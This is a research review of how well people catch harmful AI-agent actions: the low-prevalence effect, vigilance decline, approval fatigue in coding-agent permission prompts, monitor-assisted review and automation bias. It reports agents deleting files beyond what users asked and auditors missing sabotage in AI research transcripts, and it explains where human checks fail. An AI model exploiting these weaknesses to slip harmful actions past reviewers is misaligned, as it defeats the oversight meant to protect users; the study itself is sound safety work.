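In the best-known experiment, published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered displays, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, and said whether each one contained a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to the summary in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013).

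Wolfe's group repeated the comparison in 2007 with simulated X-rays of packed bags, which are harder to search. Participants missed 20% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when only 2% of bags did. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and signs of cancer, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

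Professional training does not prevent people from missing rare threats. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners during the final evaluation of their course. The screeners searched five blocks of simulated bags. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat, and the screeners received feedback on each answer. The fifth block returned to rare threats without feedback.

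The screeners detected threats better in the fourth block than in the first three. Some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, where they were still more willing to call something a threat. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute this pattern to a changed expectation of how common threats were. But all the screeners went through the blocks in the same order, so practice may have helped too. They were also new to the job. The best evidence on experience comes from Caruso and colleagues' pooled data, in which professionals' answers did not shift significantly more or less than novices'.

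Some threats are far rarer than the targets in these experiments. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed records from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated X-rays of bags. Of the game's 78 forbidden items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

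These frequencies are for particular items, not for forbidden items in general, so a player who often finds scissors can still be bad at finding dynamite. Similarly, Mitroff and Biggs note that about 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but one particular sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05%. If the result also applies to reviewing AI agents' actions, a reviewer who regularly catches agents deleting the wrong files may still miss one that copies a password, because agents almost never do that.

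The phone data are less conclusive about the cause than an experiment would be, because the researchers did not randomly assign how often each item appeared. The rarest items may also have been the hardest to recognise, and players had certainly had less practice at finding them.

### A stricter standard for saying "threat"

Rarity might lower people's sensitivity or only make their criterion for saying "target" stricter. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a low base rate of targets, between 1% and 30%, with a base rate of about half. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations, which is consistent with zero.

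The true shift in criterion is probably smaller. The less precise studies found larger shifts, which can happen when researchers don't publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the necessary data were missing.

The criterion moves the other way when targets are very common. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of a study by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target and participants raised more false alarms than usual. If people simply rushed whichever answer they gave most often, they should also have answered "target" faster, but they didn't.

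*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports enough detail to quantify the shift. Twenty volunteers searched for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The d′ in the table is calculated from the average results of the ten who could not.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarm rate | d′ | Tools missed when corrections were possible |
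|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 10% |

Misses tripled and false alarms fell by more than 90%, while d′ stayed the same. The two d′ values match more closely than we should expect from so little data, since the false alarm rate in the bottom row is based on about six false alarms by ten people.

A stricter criterion is not necessarily a bias, because it can reduce the total number of mistakes. In 1,000 displays with 20 tools, someone with the error rates in the bottom row would miss about six tools and raise fewer than one false alarm, or about seven mistakes in all. Someone with the error rates in the top row would miss only two tools but raise about seven false alarms, or about nine mistakes. The stricter criterion is therefore better if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but worse if a miss is more than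 about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

Fleck and Mitroff had told their volunteers to treat the task like airport security and that it was imperative not to miss a "dangerous" item. They had also warned them that tools would be rare and that they should resist automatically answering "no". Under those instructions, the shift toward "no" was a mistake, and the warning did not prevent it. But the volunteers received $15 or course credit regardless of accuracy, so a miss did not reduce their compensation.

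### Stopping too soon and pressing the wrong key

People stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and if they stop before reaching the target, they will miss it however ready they are to say "threat". They answer "no target" more quickly, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that they look at fewer of the objects in each display. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people answered about a quarter of a second faster in the trials leading up to a tool they missed than in those leading up to one they found.

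Making people slow down may not solve the problem. In the 2007 baggage research, Wolfe's group gave participants "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but the participants still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that participants may have avoided the penalty by waiting before they began to search. Caruso and colleagues note, however, that other researchers have reduced the shift in criterion by forcing people to delay their answers. Stopping the search early probably causes some of the misses, but the results vary too much across experiments to say what share.

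Fleck and Mitroff favoured a third explanation: people see the target but have already pressed the key for "no". When only 2% of displays contained a tool, people who could correct their answers initially missed 27% of the tools. Corrections reduced this to 10%, or from about five to about two of the 20 tools each person encountered. People used the correction key almost entirely to fix misses, and since nobody gave them feedback, they must have noticed the mistakes themselves.

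The constant d′ in the table fits this explanation and a stricter criterion equally well, because a habit of pressing "no" also lowers hits and false alarms together. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct their responses, but their results don't support so strong a claim. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. The rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, the test could easily have failed to detect a real increase.

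Later experiments found that letting people correct their answers often doesn't help much. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people who could make corrections still frequently missed some types of rare targets. In another task, people judged whether two photographs, taken about a year and a half apart, showed the same face. They missed a larger share of the mismatches when one pair in ten was a mismatch than when half were, even when they could change their first answer.

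The correction key helped Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers because they took less than three seconds per display and could recognise a tool at a glance. It can't help someone who never looked at the target, or who looked and decided it was harmless. A reviewer who approves an AI agent's commands with a single keystroke, dozens of times an hour, is prone to the same kind of slip. Noticing the mistake a moment later helps only if the command has not yet run or can be undone.

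### Does detection get worse with time?

In 1948 Mackworth published experiments on the vigilance decrement, in which British air force radar operators watched a clock-like device for occasional irregular jumps of the hand. They began to miss more of the jumps after 10 to 15 minutes, and their performance levelled off at its lowest point after 30 minutes, according to *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015). Short breaks restored their performance.

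In many later studies, people became less able over time to tell a signal from background events (lower sensitivity) and more inclined to say there was no signal (a stricter criterion). Rarity mostly affects the criterion, so a fall in sensitivity during a shift suggests a cause other than the prevalence effect.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Some think close watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than people can recover it. Others think watching is so monotonous that the mind wanders. Breaks should help in either case, but extra work should hurt if attention is depleted and might help if people are bored. Mackworth's operators did worse when they also had to listen for a telephone, which supports the depletion explanation.

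Speed and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 42 studies that partly supports that idea. Sensitivity generally fell more when events came faster, as expected if each event uses up attention, but it fell less for simple sensory comparisons, such as judging which of two visible lines was longer. The disagreement affects how the job should be designed, because a lighter load would address depletion, while more variety would address boredom.

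The kind of watching a job involves also matters. In the classic experiments the signal lasted at most a second and a half, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss it, whereas an airport screener can stop the belt and look for as long as necessary. Evidence is mixed on whether detection declines over time in jobs like this. Speed and colleagues cite a study of people searching for weeds from the air, whose detection fell significantly over several hours, and another of aircraft inspectors, who showed no decline in four hours of work at their own pace. Inspectors may also get natural breaks. One review found that they often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes before another part of the job interrupts them.

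US airport screeners worked on the X-ray machine for no more than 30 minutes at a time. People often justified this limit by citing research on vigilance, but Speed and colleagues could not establish where the limit came from. They planned an experiment with about 240 screeners to test it.

An analyst reading a stored log, or a reviewer reading the record of an agent's work, is more like the aircraft inspector than the radar operator, because the text stays on the screen and the reader sets the pace. Someone watching an agent's commands scroll past as it works is closer to Mackworth's operators, so the 10-to-15-minute figure is more relevant to them.

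### Rare attacks in email

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the prevalence effect on a computer security task. Participants did simulated office work that involved 300 emails with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (three, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell with the logarithm of the attack rate, much as it did in the phone game.

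Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which automatic filters remove most attacks before anybody sees them, which makes the remaining attacks rarer and people worse at catching them. They also point out that somebody could create these conditions deliberately to attack the human operator instead of the software.

The paradox is a reason to expect a person to catch a smaller share of attacks when a good filter removes most of them first, but it is hardly a reason to do without the filter. If a filter cuts the number of attacks from 60 to three and the person misses all three, the filter has done harm only if the person would have missed fewer than three of the original 60, or under 5%, without it. The experiment also provides little evidence of how steeply any one person's detection rate falls, because a participant who faced three attacks could only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

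In a 2014 experiment by Sawyer and others, people monitored a simulated stream of network activity for signs of an attack. They detected fewer attacks as the session went on, and did worse when attacks were rarer or events came faster. As in the classic vigilance experiments, participants did not control the pace at which information arrived.

FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, a news report, describes a related experiment with video. After half an hour of training, 108 people watched changing views of a building's interior for two hours. When only two threats occurred, people missed about 45% of them. The researcher, Gelernter, attributed the misses to inattentional blindness, in which people who have seen a lot of ordinary behaviour keep seeing it even when something else happens. Lapses of attention could also explain the misses, since a threat on video may be visible only briefly.

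### How far does this apply to reviewers of AI actions?

No one in these experiments had to read code or judge what an AI agent was allowed to do. People searching bags for guns know what a gun looks like, but a harmful command can look ordinary. Reading a command also takes longer than glancing at a picture, so reviewers should press the wrong button by accident less often, but they have more reason to stop early.

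The effect also occurs when people aren't searching for an object. In one experiment (Weatherford, 2021), untrained people compared a face with the photograph on an identity card. They wrongly accepted fake cards more often when 10% were fake than when fakes were more common. This task is closer to a reviewer's, because the suspicious item is already in front of the person, who only has to decide whether to accept it.

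A reviewer's base rate, the share of items they see that are harmful, depends on what the automated system removes first. An email filter removes attacks, so almost all the mail a person sees is harmless. A monitor that flags suspicious actions for review raises the base rate, because the actions it leaves out are mostly harmless. In the worked example in the first section, 0.1% of all actions were harmful, compared with 8.3% of flagged ones. The rate among flagged actions is close to the one-in-ten condition in which volunteers in the 2005 experiment missed 16% of targets, and far above the one-in-a-hundred condition in which they missed 30%. Someone who reads a random sample of unflagged actions would face a lower base rate than almost any of the laboratory studies tested.

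Results at still higher base rates are fairly encouraging. In the first of Madhavan and colleagues' experiments, students who trained with targets in 20% of the bags found 57% of the targets, while those who trained with targets in 50% found 75%. But the first group had seen only 80 targets in training, and the second had seen 200. In a final block, where both groups had targets in 20% of the bags, the first group found 72% and the second 78%. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from lack of practice, and the students who had trained at 50% did not do noticeably worse when the rate fell to 20%.

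Flagging has a drawback that these comparisons leave out. The researchers changed how many displays contained a target but did not change the displays without one. A monitor flags the harmless actions that look most like harmful ones, so the reviewer sees a higher share of harmful actions but a harder set of cases. The higher share should make the reviewer more willing to say "harmful" but no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

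Blocking controls can undo some of the gain. If a classifier stops the obvious attacks and passes only doubtful actions to a person, harmful actions may become rare again among those the person sees. This is Sawyer and Hancock's paradox in a different setting, so companies that improve their classifiers would have to keep measuring how often reviewers catch the remaining harm.

Feedback may be the largest difference between the laboratory and the job. In Caruso and colleagues' data, the shift in criterion was larger in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers of AI actions seldom, if ever, get an answer that quickly, so the experiments with feedback may exaggerate the shift in reviewers' criterion. The shift would probably not disappear, since neither Fleck and Mitroff's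 volunteers nor the airport screeners had feedback when targets were rare.

In some tasks, people who get no feedback make the opposite error and over-report rare things. Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items into categories one at a time, then made one category rarer. People began to put things in that category that they had previously left out. As unethical research proposals became less common, for instance, participants began to reject innocuous ones. Caruso and colleagues report that this reversal is typical of sorting tasks, whereas in searches for road hazards and cancerous cells, withholding feedback only removed the usual shift towards missing rare targets. Reviewers of flagged actions do both tasks, since they search a record for evidence and then classify the action as harmful or harmless. Rarity could therefore lead them to approve too much or block too much, and a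 company can find out which only by testing its reviewers on cases with known answers.

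## How well do people catch harmful or faulty work by AI agents?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 people were shown a single dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary requests. The company used the results to justify starting new sessions on most individual and team plans in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts. The change took effect on 14 August. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar option that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, in April.

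### One dangerous command

A research vendor recruited paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

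Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

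Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would explain this drop, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them may reach the fiftieth sooner, and Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to insert the command.

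Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work with coding agents. After a run of harmless prompts, it is reasonable to expect another. But reading and understanding a clearly dangerous command should outweigh that expectation, so many of the testers probably didn't read it.

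### How far to trust the comparison

The testers risked little by approving a harmful command. A tester who noticed that a command would delete files could reasonably think that the files belonged to the vendor and that refusing would only delay a paid session. Approving the command may then have been sensible, though it would be a serious mistake for a developer at work. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

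The study gave each tester only one dangerous command, so it also can't show whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester pays attention about one time in seven. A company could address the first problem by choosing its reviewers well, but not the second.

Catch rates alone don't show how well the testers or the classifier could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Anthropic does not report how often either blocked harmless commands in this study. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8. The classifier's d′ would be about 3.9 if it had the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic had measured earlier on its employees' work. On these rough figures, the classifier was much better at telling the two kinds of command apart, and not just stricter.

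Anthropic was assessing its own product and had commercial reasons to want the change. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more sets of code changes. Even so, a developer protecting real files could do several times better than the testers and fall well short of the classifier's 89%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

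The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the automated checkers in three coding products, including Claude Code, missed 67% to 92% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

The study also did not measure careful review. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that the change was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice assumes that people check more carefully when the stakes are high, which may be true, but these testers could not show whether it is.

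### What users approve in practice

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, though most of the prompts are probably harmless. However, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than commands. That is likely, since a plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives when the user is already thinking about the task. But people can also reject a harmless plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at catching harm.

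Many users have turned off at least some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete or send files. 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

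People who stop approving each step don't necessarily stop paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose with experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Some of them may have moved from approving commands to watching the work and stepping in. This can stop an agent that is going in the wrong direction, but it is too slow to stop a single command that does its damage in a second.

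Developers' accounts are consistent with these figures. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving each request defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

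In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If they do, real users should catch more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. But people tend to overstate how careful they are, and someone who clicks without reading won't notice which requests deserve a closer look.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, the users had chosen their own modes. People who work on live systems may prefer to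 approve each action themselves, and mistakes there would do more damage whoever did the checking.

### When the prompt hides the harm

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, and the rest described security flaws or demonstrated ways to exploit them. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads "~" as that directory. In another, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In the reports that showed whether users could recover what they had lost, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

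Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, so they had no prompt to judge. In 31, including some of the same reports, the user got a prompt but could not tell from it what would happen. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of existing products, finds that most approval prompts show a raw command like this on a single line.

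These reports can't show how often users catch harmful actions, because people rarely post about commands they refused and can't report damage they never noticed. Zhong and colleagues also developed a file system intended to solve the problem. But the reports do show that, with some prompts, even a careful user would miss the harm.

An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, and saw one of four types of prompt. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

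| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

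The d′ values, calculated from the approval rates, suggest that the fuller prompts helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than only making them refuse more. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and the further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the complete log, volunteers approved a third of the unsafe requests.

People also did much better than Anthropic's testers in a study that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of these seven. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes,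 since most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed. Excluding that action, they allowed 32%.

Overreach was common in Yan's study and the session was short, so approval fatigue had little time to develop. The results still cast doubt on the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and asked people only about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. They allowed 46% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for four categories of action, mostly choosing to be asked each time. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but allowed 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Having a model or a set of rules may have made participants in these two groups feel safer.

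### Faulty work that looks finished

An agent can cause harm through a single command, but also by delivering work with a mistake that the user doesn't notice before relying on it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not catch in the other two. The instructions explained that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

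Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%). They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have done little to identify the bad decisions. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar result for 86 programmers who judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true when a program runs. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both.

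Participants in the first study did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra step was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

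Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have found the missed defects. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

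After the first round of three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They resolved 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice could have produced the same improvement, because the study had no group without feedback.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. If their extra care had simply worn off, they should have resolved about 39%, the rate for participants who met the silent defect before any visible failure in that round. Only six people contributed to the 9% figure, so chance or a weaker group probably accounts for part of the difference.

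### Users and dedicated reviewers

Most of these people were approving the work of an agent they were using themselves. Dedicated reviewers, whose job is to judge flagged actions, should catch a good deal more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, though none of these studies shows how much more. Reviewers have no deadline on the task, while a user wants it finished and loses time by refusing. They also know that a monitor has found something suspicious. A user who has to approve every command sees mostly harmless ones and gets no warning when one is dangerous.

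Users have a large advantage over reviewers because they know what they meant. The user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" knew whether that included the branches on the server, but a reviewer has to work it out from the record. The findings on uninformative prompts should therefore apply at least as strongly to reviewers. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were already close to a reviewer's position, since they judged requests against restrictions somebody else had set.

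Overconfidence and badly aimed checks probably carry over as well. Kaufman and Murali's programmers only had to judge the assertions, and they still did poorly. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors had AI assistance and 90 minutes per case, and knew that about half the cases were bad. They still rated a bad case as more suspicious than a good one only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and fully identified 17% of the flaws. Haste, a conflicting goal and rare targets can't explain that result. However, the cases were much harder to judge than a single command, so the results are weak evidence about reviewers who judge one action at a time.

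The monitor's precision partly determines whether reviewers will tire as the testers seemed to. At the 8.3% precision in the first section's example, long runs of harmless flags are rare. If only one flag in 1,000 is real, most runs of 50 will be entirely harmless, much as they are for a user who is asked to approve every command. A reviewer may also judge hundreds of cases a week, far more than the testers saw.

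Standing approvals should matter less with a dedicated reviewer, who usually can't switch off the flags. But some actions will still go unreviewed, and whoever sets the monitor's threshold and the size of the review team decides which ones, instead of the user.

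## Does advice from an AI correct reviewers' errors or add to them?

When a reviewer judges a flagged action, the monitor usually supplies a score, a summary or a recommended decision. This advice can help the reviewer notice something they would have overlooked, or lead them to abandon a correct judgement.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by blocking a harmless action because the monitor rated it dangerous. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Anchoring is a related effect in which a person's later judgement tends to stay too close to the first piece of information they see. A reviewer who sees a low risk score before reading the record may be less suspicious than one who reads the record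 first.

People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject software's advice despite evidence that the software is more reliable than they are. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

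### Phishing reports with planted mistakes

The most relevant experiment is a randomised trial of a Microsoft product, an AI agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional security analysts judge 25 real emails each, five of them malicious. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for each email. (A third group had the emails in the agent's order but did not know that an AI was involved.)

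The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two for each analyst by labelling a malicious email "not malicious" and a harmless one "malicious". He told the analysts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the emails they saw.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts without AI who were right | Analysts with AI who were right |
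|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 52% | 46% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 83% | 54% |

Wrong "not malicious" verdicts from the AI increased errors the most. Analysts who saw one missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without AI. Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept them without checking. But each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 points more.

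Some of this deference was sensible. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so calling an email malicious gave a higher expected score only if the chance that it was malicious was above 20%. When the AI's verdict was "not malicious", that chance was 5%, so an analyst who could tell nothing from the email itself should have accepted the verdict. The advice seems to have made analysts demand more evidence before they called an email malicious. It seems to have had little effect on how well they could tell malicious emails from harmless ones, which is measured by d′. On the emails that the AI judged "not malicious", d′ was about 1.3 without AI advice and 1.2 with it.

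### Do experts resist wrong advice?

Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online crowd workers tasks in which they had no stake. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task for performance pay, and they still missed far more threats after wrong advice.

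Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task, this time seeing an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of assessments an expert replaced a good estimate with a worse one after wrong advice. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since no group repeated the task without the AI. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

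The AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier figure. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but they also cite a rule that it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice half the weight. The results under time pressure look more like a real bias. Rushed experts relied on the AI more, and although they did not accept wrong advice more often, their resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on it less.

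*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a radiology experiment that found a much larger effect. Radiologists reading mammograms were right about 80% of the time, but only 20% to 45% when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The 20% to 45% covers only cases with wrong advice, whereas the 7% is a share of all assessments, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to.

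Training may help people use advice well. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person identified a military target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their courses cover decision-making with AI, but the two groups differed in many other ways, so the courses may not be the reason.

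The phishing analysts also rejected good advice. They overruled 14% of the correct "not malicious" verdicts. Because correct ones were so common, only about one in six of the "not malicious" verdicts they overruled was wrong. Overruling them would be worthwhile if missing a malicious email were more than five times as bad as a false alarm. The experiment's scoring made it four times as bad, so by that standard the analysts overruled slightly too often.

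A better monitor may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately flawed one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### When the AI does better alone

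Weighting each row of the phishing results by its number of emails gives analysts' overall performance with and without advice. The last line shows how analysts would have performed if they had accepted every verdict, including the planted mistakes.

| | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails cleared | All emails judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 82% | 64% | 68% |
| Analysts with AI | 81% | 84% | 83% |
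| AI's verdicts alone | 80% | 95% | 92% |

The advice made analysts much more accurate, but accepting every verdict would have made them more accurate still. They caught almost the same share of malicious emails with the advice as without it, but missed different ones. If an attacker could test emails against the same agent and send only those it passed, analysts would catch 54% of them instead of 83%.

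People working with AI commonly perform somewhere between the person alone and the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Their October 2026 analysis covers 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

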